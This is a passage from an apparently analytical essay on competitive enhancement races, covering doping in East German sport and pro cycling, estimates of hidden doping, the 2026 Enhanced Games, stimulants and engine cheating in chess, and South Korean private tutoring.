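Bodily risk isn't enough by itself, though. Societies let people accept it in mining, deep-sea fishing and night work. They also allow dangerous sports, as Maslen and colleagues note, because adults can decide which risks are worth taking. Risky jobs at least pay the worker and provide other people with goods such as coal or fish.

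The objection to an enhancement race is stronger, because people may take the risk for no benefit if rivals' gains cancel out. It is strongest when an enhancement harms the body, adds little output and is hard to give up. Nicotine pouches fit this description better than literacy or a single dose of Dexedrine on a combat flight.

Military pilots face more direct pressure to take stimulants than almost any civilian, yet that pressure is better justified, because a pilot who stays awake protects other people as well as a career. An office worker who takes Adderall to keep up with a colleague hasn't been ordered to take it and signs no form, but may be taking the risk for no benefit to anyone.

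The argument from bodily risk also applies to long hours. Like drugs, they can damage health, and their competitive advantage disappears when rivals work them too. Governments already limit working hours partly for this reason, and few people regard the limits as an attack on personal freedom. Anyone who would ban taking Adderall to compete but permit a 72-hour week has to explain why the drug is the greater threat to health.

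## Doping in sport and the Enhanced Games

Sport has the best-documented enhancement races, because only one athlete can win each event and officials have spent decades trying to catch those who take drugs. But its most notorious doping program, in East Germany, relied mainly on direct coercion rather than competitive pressure. It went much further than the US Air Force, which told its pilots what was in their pills, whereas many East German athletes were not told what they were taking.

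### East Germany's state program

East Germany introduced its doping program in 1974 to win more medals. By 1989 it had given drugs to an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 young people, some only 13, according to *East German doping victims still lack adequate support* (Holmberg, 2026). Most received anabolic steroids, which are related to testosterone and build muscle. In *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (1997), Werner Franke and Brigitte Berendonk reconstructed the program from secret theses and reports. Hundreds of doctors and scientists had worked on doping since 1966, and several thousand athletes a year took male hormones. The doctors concentrated on women and girls because the hormones worked particularly well on them.

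Many East German athletes did not know what they were taking. DW's *GDR sports doping casts long shadow* describes a woman whose coaches gave her blue pills from age 11 and called them vitamins. A former junior boxer told DW that anyone who asked awkward questions about the pills had to leave. His training group shrank from 21 boys to four in two years, though some probably left for other reasons.

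The drugs seem to have worked. East Germany had only about 17 million people, but it won the second-most gold medals at both the 1976 and 1980 Olympics. Special sports schools and early selection of talented children probably helped too.

Franke and Berendonk found that doctors at the time recorded damaging side effects in the doped athletes, including some that needed surgery. Former athletes quoted by NZ Herald blame the drugs for heart deformities, liver failure and cancer. It is hard to tell how many of these illnesses the drugs caused, because nobody compared the athletes with similar people who had trained without the drugs.

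Compensation was small and late. In 1998 some of the doctors and politicians responsible received fines and suspended sentences. A state fund later paid 10,400 euros each to 193 of 308 claimants, according to DW's *GDR Doping Victims Compensated* (2005). Those 193 were fewer than 2% of the people the state had drugged. Accounts of a second settlement differ. DW says that 184 athletes each received 9,250 euros from the German Olympic sports body and the drug company Jenapharm. NZ Herald says the sports body distributed nearly 2.9 million euros to 157 people, or about 18,500 each. That is twice DW's figure, so DW may have counted only one of two equal payments.

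After parliament backed a new aid law in December 2015, a victims' group told The Local that it was receiving an "immense" number of applications, many from people who had kept quiet out of shame. But in July 2026 the government's commissioner for victims of the dictatorship said that doped athletes still lacked suitable support.

West Germany had no central doping plan, but Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* reports that doping was widespread there too between 1970 and 1990, and that minors also received drugs. The two governments may have been competing with each other, but a child who thinks the drugs are vitamins isn't choosing to dope to keep up with rivals.

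### Keeping up in professional cycling

Professional cycling around 2000 is a much better example of a race between individuals. Many riders injected erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which lets the blood carry more oxygen. Officials had no test for it until 2000.

In October 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) published its evidence against Lance Armstrong, who had won the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005. Eleven of his former teammates testified. George Hincapie, who rode with Armstrong in all seven wins, said he had realized early in his career that riders could not compete at the highest level without drugs. This pressure almost exactly fits bioethicists' definition of indirect coercion. Christian Vande Velde described more direct pressure, saying Armstrong told him he would have to follow a doctor's doping program if he wanted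 to stay on the team.

USADA linked 20 of the 21 top-three places in those seven Tours to likely doping. Much of the advantage must therefore have canceled out, as it does when both analysts take the drug. Some of it probably remained, since some riders had better doctors or responded better to EPO, and nobody knows who would have won without doping.

The riders had a reason to emphasize the pressure on them, since those still racing received bans of only six months. But they also incriminated themselves, and their accounts largely agree. Riders could refuse to dope, but they suffered for it. Other riders shunned the French rider Christophe Bassons, who wrote openly about doping during the 1999 Tour, and he left the race before the end.

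### Estimating hidden use

Armstrong never served a ban for a positive test, so counts of positive tests can miss a lot of doping. Surveys can miss it too if athletes are afraid to answer honestly. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes with a method that protects each person's answer. They ran the survey at two events in 2011, the athletics world championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

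Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. They pressed "yes" or "no" on a tablet, and only they knew which question they had answered.

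Researchers can still work out the total. At the world championships, about 550 of 1,202 athletes said yes. About a third of the athletes, or 401, should have had the birthday question, and half of those, about 200, should have said yes to it. The other 350 yeses must have come from the 801 or so athletes who had the doping question, and 350 out of 801 is about 44%. More generally:

estimated share who doped = (share who said yes − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

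Ulrich and colleagues' exact estimate was 43.6%. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a later review, only 0.5% of the drug tests at the same championships were positive.

#### What could be wrong with the 44%

Some athletes may have pressed a button without reading the question. When Ulrich and colleagues dropped the fastest half of the answers, their estimate fell from 43.6% to 29.9%, so they now describe the result as "at least 30%". Random answers pull the estimate toward 50%, but they are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 43.6%. If only 20% of athletes had doped, almost four in five would have had to answer at random to produce that estimate.

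A habit of pressing "yes" would distort the estimate more. The appendix to the 2018 paper concludes that no plausible mistake could have inflated the estimate by more than 3 percentage points, but one of its tables contradicts this. If 20% of athletes had pressed "yes" regardless of the question, the true figure would be 23.4%. It is hard to see why so many would do that, particularly since "yes" appeared on the left for some athletes and on the right for others. Dopers who lied would bias the estimate downward, and if 20% of them denied doping, the true figure would be 54.6%.

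*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower estimate for the same championships. Athletes had also read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported how many of the five were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so athletes who hadn't doped should average 2 and those who had should average 3. The actual average was about 1.8, which would imply an impossible doping rate of minus 20%. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had chosen a low number to protect themselves, and after allowing for this they estimated that 21.2% had doped.

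Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes might also have lost count. Under that assumption, the same answers imply that at least 36.7% had doped. Ulrich and colleagues also pointed out that Petróczi and colleagues' method estimates that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used dietary supplements, while other studies find that about 70% of elite athletes use them. This discrepancy is a serious problem for the lower estimate, but Ulrich and colleagues' alternative fits the answers from the world championships less well than the model it was meant to replace.

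Blood samples provide a check that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) analyzed blood from all the competitors at the 2011 championships and compared the results with those expected from doped and undoped athletes. Surveys of other groups generally find less doping. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used indirect questions. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) asked American athletes directly in an anonymous survey.

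| Group | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 world championships | Positive drug tests | 0.5% |
| 2011 world championships | Birthday or doping question | 43.6% (29.9% without the fastest half) |
| 2011 world championships | Count of true statements | 21.2% or at least 36.7%, depending on the model |
| 2011 world championships, endurance athletes | Blood values (blood doping only) | 18% |
| Competitive athletes in samples covering several sports | Pooled indirect surveys, past year | 14.1% |
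| American elite athletes, 2020 | Direct questions, past year | 6.5–9.2% |

The American figure includes cannabis, which 4.2% had used in competition but which few people would take to improve their performance. For the 2011 championships, a doping rate anywhere from about 20% to 45% seems possible, and even 20% would be 40 times the rate of positive tests.

Some athletes also take drugs to improve their cognition. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites an indirect survey of about 3,000 triathletes, in which 15.1% had used illegal or prescription drugs for this purpose in the past year, slightly more than the 13.0% who had doped physically. Among German adults in general, 7.8% admitted to using such drugs for mental performance, but they answered direct questions, so the real difference may be smaller.

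### How anti-doping works

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies founded in 1999, publishes a list of hundreds of banned substances and methods. It bans steroids and EPO at all times, but stimulants such as amphetamine only in competition. An athlete can therefore take Adderall to get through a hard week of training, as long as no trace remains on the day of the event.

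Steroids build muscle during months of training and may be undetectable by the day of the race, so officials also test athletes at home, without warning. The International Testing Agency reports that it collected 54.6% of its 2024 samples outside competition (ITA, 2025). At the Paris Olympics that year, officials tested 39% of the athletes, according to The Star (2024). They will keep the samples for up to ten years so they can retest them as tests improve.

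Officials use the athlete biological passport to detect the effects of doping rather than the drug itself. They repeatedly measure hemoglobin, the share of young red cells and other values in an athlete's blood, and a statistical model calculates that person's expected range. Values outside the range can lead to a ban even if no laboratory has found a drug. According to *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control*, by 2018 the passport had led to sanctions against more than 100 athletes and helped officials decide whom to test for EPO.

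Athletes who need a banned drug for an illness can apply for a medical exemption. Sports bodies review the application themselves instead of relying on the athlete's doctor, which makes the exemption less likely to become a loophole like the ADHD diagnosis that lets a student take Adderall without breaking university rules. Ireland approved only four new exemptions in 2024.

A first deliberate offense usually brings a four-year ban. Missing three tests in 12 months can bring a two-year ban, as it did for Canadian swimmer Penny Oleksiak in 2025, according to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*.

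#### What it costs

Ireland carried out 2,029 anti-doping tests in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Sport Ireland carried out 2029 anti-doping tests in 2024* (2025). Its anti-doping program spent 2.94 million euros that year, or about 1,450 euros per test, including salaries and education. Laboratories worldwide analyzed 288,865 samples in 2023 and found banned substances in 0.80% of them, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. At Ireland's spending per test, each positive result would cost about 180,000 euros.

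Anti-doping rules also intrude heavily on athletes' privacy, and few office workers would accept similar rules for a chance of promotion. Leading athletes must tell officials where they will be for one hour of every day and urinate in front of an official. They also worry about breaking the rules by accident. One athlete told Davoren and colleagues, "I am constantly afraid of taking anything", and mentioned ordinary painkillers and eye drops.

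### When testing makes abstaining the better choice

Like a university's penalty for study drugs, a ban makes abstaining the better choice if its cost times the chance of getting caught exceeds the net gain from doping. With the analysts' numbers, that gain is 7. If an athlete earns 30 a year on average, a four-year ban costs 120, so testing deters doping if a doper's chance of getting caught in a given year is more than about 6%.

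It's unclear whether real testing meets this condition, because we can't calculate a doper's chance of getting caught without knowing how many athletes dope. In 2021 USADA sanctioned 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested, or about 1%. Assuming all 32 had doped, a doper's risk was about 11% if 9% of the tested athletes had doped, which is high enough to meet the condition, but only 5% if 20% had, which is too low. We can't tell from the estimates above which is closer to the truth.

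A ban also deters athletes less near the end of their careers. An athlete with one season left loses only 30, and would dope unless the risk of being caught were above 23%. Taking back old medals after a retest helps deter doping because it gives even retired athletes something to lose.

Direct evidence that anti-doping programs have reduced doping is weak. Faiss and colleagues expected less blood doping after athletics adopted the athlete biological passport in 2011. Their estimate for endurance athletes fell from 18% in 2011 to 15% in 2013, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only two years, and the athletes in 2011 already knew that officials would test everyone's blood, which may have discouraged some of them from doping.

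The share of positive tests is no better a guide, because a high rate can mean that more athletes are doping or that officials are better at choosing whom to test. In France the share fell from 0.87% in 2023 to 0.75% in 2024, according to AFLD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025), while India's 3.6% was more than double the rate of any other country that does a lot of testing. Repeating Ulrich and colleagues' survey at current championships, as they suggested, would be a much better way to find out whether doping has declined.

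### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company called Enhanced held a competition in Las Vegas that let athletes dope, but only with drugs that American regulators had approved. Winners received $250,000, with a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. Folsom (2026) reported in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* that every competitor would earn something. Of the 42 athletes, 39 took performance-enhancing drugs. The company says that 91% of those 39 took testosterone, 79% growth hormone and 62% stimulants such as Adderall.

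The usual count is 23 events in three sports, but the published results cover 26: two sprints, nine swimming races, 14 weightlifting contests and a deadlift. The usual count probably leaves out three weightlifting contests in which the listed athlete has no valid result, and treats the deadlift as weightlifting.

Only one performance beat a world record. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 m freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He wore a type of suit that swimming's governing body bans because it makes swimmers faster. Three winners said they had taken no drugs.

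| Event | Winner | Drugs? | Time (seconds) | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 50 m freestyle | Kristian Gkolomeev | Yes | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Men's 100 m freestyle | Kristian Gkolomeev | Yes | 46.60 | 46.40 |
| Men's 50 m backstroke | Hunter Armstrong | Said no | 24.21 | 23.55 |
| Men's 100 m sprint | Fred Kerley | Said no | 9.97 | 9.58 |
| Women's 100 m sprint | Tristan Evelyn | Said no | 11.25 | 10.49 |

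#### What the results can show

These results don't show that the drugs are ineffective. The competitors' median age was 32, and many were past their best or had never been among the best in the world. The man who came last in the 100 m took 10.87 seconds, which would have placed him fourth in a Toronto school final that year. The three winners who said they were clean were all younger than the median, at 25, 28 and 31. Armstrong won his backstroke race by more than a second, most likely because he was a much better backstroke swimmer than the others.

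Comparing athletes with their younger selves is more informative. At 35, Megan Romano swam the 50 m freestyle faster than she had at 22, and Emily Barclay took two seconds off her best time in the 100 m. These are large improvements, but the suits, the prize money and well-funded training could all have contributed. James Magnussen, a former world champion who also took drugs, finished last in the 100 m freestyle. To isolate the effect of the drugs, the organizers would have had to give some swimmers a placebo and put everyone in the same suits.

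The results show that a few months of doping can't turn a moderately strong field into a record-breaking one. They also show that a good enough clean athlete can beat rivals who dope.

The Games also don't show what would happen to the Olympics if officials stopped testing. Almost everyone who competed in Las Vegas took drugs, but people willing to dope were more likely to enter. Money seems to have attracted them more than any need to keep up with rivals. The British swimmer Ben Proud received no prize money for his 2024 Olympic silver medal but won $522,000 in Las Vegas. Stewart (2026) reports in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* that eight national-team swimmers, including Olympic champions, asked Armstrong how to enter the next Games.

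#### Selling the products

Enhanced also sells performance products, which it advertised between events. Astrid Bjørnebekk, a steroid researcher at Oslo University Hospital, thought the Games seemed almost secondary to an online marketplace for hormones and peptides. Games like these can pay for themselves without ticket sales if enough viewers become customers. Investors seem to have been unimpressed, since the company's share price fell by 70% afterward. The company is still pursuing records, and On Line Opinion's *Why the Enhanced Games offer of $US10 million* (2026) discusses its offer for beating Usain Bolt's 100 m time in 2027.

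According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, the company's promotional materials also cited an assumed high rate of doping to suggest that many athletes secretly take drugs, although the available data suggest that most do not. A company that sells enhancements to office workers could make the same claim about their colleagues, and nobody would have test results to contradict it.

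### Why offices are harder to police

Sport has one main rule-maker, WADA. An athlete who refuses its tests can't compete in the Olympics for any country, and chess players, whose federation also tests for drugs, are in a similar position. Exceptions include the big American leagues, which negotiate their own rules with players, and now the Enhanced Games. By contrast, an analyst who dislikes her employer's drug tests can apply to another firm. Her employer may also be reluctant to test if it thinks its competitors benefit from their staff taking stimulants. Firms would then face the same dilemma as the two analysts, and only a government or an industry-wide agreement could resolve it.

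A sporting event also has a fixed time and place, so WADA can limit its ban on stimulants to competition. A promotion depends on months of work. If an analyst takes modafinil in March to finish a report that impresses her boss, a test in December won't detect it. Catching her would require random tests throughout the year. Testing each of Germany's 42 million workers once a year would cost about 61 billion euros at Irish prices. Ordinary workplace tests are much cheaper, but even at a tenth of the price, the total would be about 6 billion euros, spent mostly on testing people who don't take drugs.

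Prizes in sport also depend almost entirely on how athletes perform relative to each other. If every swimmer in a final were 1% slower, the same person would win and the audience would hardly notice, so the public loses very little from a ban on drugs. A ban at work can do more damage, because the value a drug adds to a worker's output may outweigh its drawbacks for her.

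## Chess after computers overtook people

Prizes in chess, as in swimming, depend on beating other competitors. But chess is mental work, and computers have been better at it than people for about 20 years. Professionals still play for money, so chess shows what can happen to enhancement once a machine is better at the job.

### How far ahead the machines are

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. Top players have since mostly stopped playing chess programs on equal terms.

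Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the rating system predicts a player's average score from their lead over the opponent:

average score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings with 2804 points, 12 more than Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Wessendorf's review of doping in chess, *Doping im Schachsport* (2026), puts the best engines at about 3400. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores an average of 0.64 points per game. Against an engine rated about 600 points above him, Carlsen could expect roughly six draws and no wins in 100 games.

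Lists that rank engines against each other give higher figures. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) rates the free engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3854, a level at which Carlsen would draw about one game in 200 and lose the rest, but states that engine ratings are no longer comparable with human ones. Engine ratings also differ between variants of chess. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one and 4093 in another. The gap between people and engines is therefore at least several hundred points, but measuring it exactly would require more games between them.

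In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that their engine could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would need about seven seconds for the whole game.

### Three stimulants and 3,059 games

The best evidence on drugs in chess is a double-blind trial by Andreas Franke, Patrik Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*. Its 39 participants were men with an official rating. The researchers excluded smokers and anyone who drank more than five cups of coffee a day, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *cognitive hyper performance effects of stimulating substances in chess players*.

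Each man played on four days and took something different each day: 400 mg of modafinil, 40 mg of methylphenidate, 400 mg of caffeine or a placebo, in two equal doses. After each dose he played ten games against the program Fritz 12, which the researchers had set to his rating. McClain (2017) reports in *Proven* that he had 15 minutes for all his moves in a game and the computer had six. A player who ran out of time lost.

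Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results significantly. All three made players think longer, so they lost more games on time. When Franke and colleagues left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. The gain from caffeine was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The ECNP press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) puts the gain from each prescription drug at about 0.05 points per game, similar to the advantage of always having the white pieces. McClain's larger figures, 15% for modafinil and 13% for methylphenidate, are relative gains adjusted for slower play, so a 15% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 57.5%.

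A gain of 0.05 points per game between equal players equals about 35 Elo points. That would put Caruana ahead of Carlsen, but it is only 3% to 6% of the gap between Carlsen and the engines. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than the previous version.

#### The problem with leaving out losses

Leaving out games lost on time can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose players win 50 games and lose 50 on a placebo, and do the same on a drug, but 2 of the losses on the placebo and 8 of the losses on the drug are on time. With those losses excluded, they score 50 out of 98 (51%) on the placebo and 50 out of 92 (54%) on the drug. The drug seems to add 3 percentage points, although it only made players think longer about positions they were going to lose anyway.

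These numbers are invented, and the drugs may have improved play in the trial. Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they kept all the games and adjusted for their length. But the drugs also affected game length, so this adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem. The unadjusted result over all the games is the safest to rely on for 15-minute chess.

#### Why the clock matters

Franke and colleagues concluded that the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, and so to calculate more thoroughly, but didn't improve the quality of thinking "per time unit".

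In a 15-minute game, extra time spent on early moves has to come from later ones. A game of 40 moves allows an average of 22.5 seconds per move. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, players on the drugs took considerably longer over moves 11 to 25. If a player makes the first ten moves at the average pace and then spends 30 seconds on each of those 15, he has only 15 seconds for each of the last 15. He may reach a better position and then lose it by rushing. In a tournament game lasting four or five hours, two extra minutes would hardly matter.

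Klaus Lieb, who led the trial with Franke, told McClain that the games had been too short and that other researchers should repeat the study with longer ones. Wessendorf's review, nine years later, cites no other drug trial in chess players.

Even in slow games, the best players might gain little. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that the drugs probably just stopped amateurs from moving too quickly, a habit coaches already teach beginners to avoid. Professionals have years of practice in dividing up their time. The knapsack trial also gives some reason to doubt a benefit, because its participants spent longer on the puzzles without solving more of them.

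Wessendorf estimates, though, that small gains from the drugs could add up to half a point over a nine-round tournament. If about a third of games are draws, half a point would raise a player's chance of finishing ahead of an equal rival from 50% to about 60%. With the analysts' prize of 60, that increase is worth about 6, slightly more than the drug's cost of 5. But the estimate assumes that players don't lose extra games on time and sleep well for nine nights, which modafinil can make difficult.

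### What one look at an engine is worth

Cheating with an engine helps far more than any of these drugs. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, the level of an ordinary club player. A full-strength copy could suggest a limited number of moves to White. Keren averaged the results over a million games for each method of choosing when to help.

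| Help | Players | Score without help | Score with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil or methylphenidate, leaving out games lost on time | Rated men against Fritz 12 | About 0.50 | About 0.55 |
| One engine move at a random moment | Engines | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| One well-timed engine move | People (Keren's estimate) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| One well-timed engine move | Engines | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed engine moves | Engines | 0.51 | 0.82 |

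The estimate is lower for people because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. Even so, one well-timed move helps more than twice as much as the drugs do.

Timing explains nearly all the benefit. In Keren's experiment, the strong engine followed the whole game and chose when to intervene. A player who checks a phone once in the toilet has to guess when to go, and a badly timed check may not help at all. An accomplice who watches the game and signals at the right moment is therefore a greater threat. The gain may also differ for grandmasters, who find more of the best moves themselves.

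### Preparation at home and cheating at the board

Players may use engines as much as they like before a game. They study an opponent's past games, have an engine look for strong or surprising opening moves, and memorize the best replies. ChessBase, which sells software for this, advertises access to six billion online games and analysis of an opponent's playing style.

Anyone can download the chess engine Stockfish for free, so having an engine gives no advantage, but a professional who refused to use one would soon fall behind. This pressure resembles an enhancement race, except that players mainly give up hours to study and probably get better at chess. Keren cites a study of professional Go, another board game, which found that players made better and more original decisions after AI surpassed them.

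Engine preparation may also make memory more valuable. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an estimate that a top player has to memorize about 100,000 opening moves. Wessendorf's view that stimulants make sense in chess only during competition overlooks this memorization. Methylphenidate, a stimulant that anti-doping rules allow outside competition, improved recall in laboratory trials. Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps players learn openings.

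Any help from an engine during a game is cheating. Igor Rausis, a Latvian grandmaster, gained more than 200 Elo points after the age of 50. Officials then caught him using a smartphone during a game, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, banned him for six years and took away his title. Cheating is easier online. Keren reports that Chess.com, a site with about 200 million members, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including a few belonging to grandmasters.

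#### Catching engine users

At important tournaments, officials check players with metal detectors and keep their phones and smartwatches in boxes during play. Anyone found with a forbidden device in the playing area loses the game. Wessendorf says these measures go far beyond the sport's drug controls.

Statistical methods look for players whose moves are too good for their rating. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), these methods almost always catch someone who uses an engine for a third of their moves over a long match, but rarely someone who uses it for a handful of moves in each game. The threshold for detection is between a fifth and a third of all moves, or about 8 to 13 in a 40-move game. Keren's cheater needed only one or two, so statistics alone can't catch the most efficient cheaters, and tournaments also have to keep devices and signals away from the players.

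Because careful cheating leaves little evidence, players can suspect almost anyone who does well. Kramnik publicly accused several players of cheating, including the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who denied it. Naroditsky, who died in October 2025, had said that people now assumed the worst whenever he started to do well. In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik from chess for two years, with the second year suspended (ChessBase, *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision*, 2026). FIDE said that players must make such allegations through its procedures and support them with evidence (Brown, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*, 2026). Kramnik said he would appeal.

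Similar suspicions about drugs or secret use of AI could develop in offices. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that regulating cognitive enhancers too early could create a culture of suspicion in the professions.

### What the drug tests have found

FIDE introduced drug testing around 2000, mainly to satisfy the International Olympic Committee and not because it had found a drug problem. FIDE follows the World Anti-Doping Agency's list of banned substances, which includes methylphenidate and modafinil but not caffeine. In Germany, a sport also needs anti-doping rules to receive government money, according to Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*.

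Wessendorf knows of no chess player who has tested positive for a stimulant. The only positive test at a German championship came in 2017, for a blood pressure drug that can hide other substances. The player had a medical reason for taking it and received no penalty. At the 2008 Chess Olympiad, Vasyl Ivanchuk, then third in the world, stormed off after a defeat without giving a sample. Officials at first treated this as a refusal, which counts as a positive test, but he received no penalty either.

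The absence of positive tests is weak evidence that players don't use stimulants, because officials test so few of them. In 2022 they took nine urine samples across three German championship tournaments. If 5% of players had been on a stimulant, there would still have been a 63% chance that nine random samples were all clean.

In a survey that questioned 1,924 German club players indirectly, an estimated 5.1% had taken drugs to improve their thinking in 2023. Use was slightly lower among weaker players. In the ENHANCE panel, 3.7% of German adults reported such use when asked directly, so chess players may not use these drugs much more than other adults.

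There is little sign that competition is pushing chess players to take drugs, although drug tests are rare and many players would like to win more. One likely reason is that studying with an engine improves a player's results more than a pill does. But chess may not be typical of mental contests. Wessendorf cites surveys in which 28% of poker players and 23% of competitive video gamers reported using prescription drugs.

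### Which jobs are like chess?

The rules keep engines out of chess because people want to watch other people play. Most employers have no reason to adopt a similar rule. A company that needs a tax return or a translation wants it to be accurate and cheap, and usually doesn't care how it would rank among work done by people.

Chess used to include some work of this kind. Tournaments often adjourned long games overnight, and players and their assistants analyzed the position by hand. Once computers could do this better, organizers largely abandoned adjournments. Nobody had been paying to watch the analysis, and organizers had no practical way to stop players from using computers in their hotel rooms.

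A few occupations resemble chess more closely.

| Occupation | What keeps AI out | Where a mental edge could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and concert musicians | Audiences want to see a person perform | Memorizing a part, winning an audition |
| Trial lawyers | Courts generally require a licensed person | Questioning a witness without time to consult AI |
| Elected politicians | The law reserves the office for people | Live debates, long campaigns |
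| Poker professionals | The rules forbid computer help during play | Staying alert through long sessions |

In all four jobs, people compete for a limited number of roles, verdicts, seats or prizes. Most of them can prepare with AI but then have to perform without it, as chess players do. Stimulants could therefore still be of some use in these jobs even after AI becomes better than people at the underlying mental work.

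Hiring could resemble chess even where the job doesn't. An employer may ban AI from an interview to see what candidates can do alone, then expect the person it hires to use AI every day. Candidates would then have much more reason to take a stimulant for the interview than for the job.

These protections depend on enforcement. A court can see whether a lawyer is reading from a screen, but an employer interviewing someone by video has trouble telling whether they are getting help from a computer, much as Chess.com does with its players. Candidates who can secretly use AI will probably gain more from it than from a stimulant, as in chess.

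Protected jobs are also too few to absorb most displaced knowledge workers. If many of these workers tried to become actors or trial lawyers, each would have a smaller chance of getting a job and, as in the Tullock model, less reason to spend on enhancement.

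## Private tutoring in South Korea and China

Private tutoring in South Korea is an example of competition over a positional good that most people have joined. Most families there pay for tutoring, whereas most American students never took study drugs.

In 2025, 75.7% of South Korean pupils had private lessons, which took up an average of 7.1 hours a week, according to The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026). Families spent 27.5 trillion won, or 458,000 won (roughly $300) a month per pupil, an average that includes pupils who had no lessons. Most tutoring takes place in private academies called hagwons. Some of the money pays for lessons in music, art and sport. In 2019, about three-quarters of pupils had private lessons of some kind, but fewer than 60% had them in school subjects, according to official figures cited in *Status Externalities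 in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023).

The table shows the 2025 spending figures by household income. The last column compares spending on one child with the midpoint of each income bracket.

| Monthly household income (won) | Monthly spending per pupil (won) | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 million | 192,000 | at least 6.4% |
| 3–4 million | 253,000 | 7.2% |
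| 4–5 million | 336,000 | 7.5% |
| 5–6 million | 405,000 | 7.4% |
| 6–7 million | 530,000 | 8.2% |
| 8 million or more | 662,000 | at most 8.3% |

Families in the top bracket spend 3.4 times as much per pupil as those in the bottom one, partly because 84.9% of pupils in the top bracket have lessons, compared with 52.8% in the bottom one. For pupils who have lessons, families in the top bracket spend about twice as much.

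These figures suggest that most income groups spend a similar share of their income for each child. Kim and colleagues found that the poor carried a heavier burden in an earlier generation, the children of women born between 1970 and 1975. The poorest fifth of families spent 8.4% of their income on private education for each child, while the richest fifth spent 5.1%. The study's figures include preschool, which takes an especially large share of a poor family's income.

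South Korean spending on private education rose by more than 60% in a decade even though the number of pupils fell, according to The Korea Times' *Private education spending surges over 60% despite shrinking student population* (2026). Spending then fell by 5.7% in 2025, the first drop since 2020. The education ministry credited its after-school programs, while a teachers' federation quoted by The Financial News blamed stagnant incomes. But spending per pupil among those who still had lessons rose by 2% that year. The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reports that households with unmarried children have since increased their spending on private education by 7.1%, while their disposable income fell by 2.9%. This increase is hard to explain if stagnant incomes were the main reason for the 2025 drop.

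### Why parents keep paying

About 69% of South Koreans aged 25 to 34 have a degree or similar qualification, so having one no longer distinguishes a job applicant, and students compete over which university they attend. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea*, a study of limits on hagwon hours, argues that the value of an average degree fell and competition for the most prestigious universities intensified. Graduates of these universities also gain contacts who help them find work. Large companies offer much better pay and security than the small firms that employ most workers. Competition for places at medical schools is particularly fierce.

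University admission depends mainly on school grades and an annual national exam. The leading universities admit the same number of people however hard applicants study, and the curfew study describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma.

South Korean pupils with good marks are more likely to have tutoring than those with poor marks, and families seem to use it largely to protect a lead. The pattern was reversed among American students who misused stimulants, many of whom seemed to be trying to catch up.

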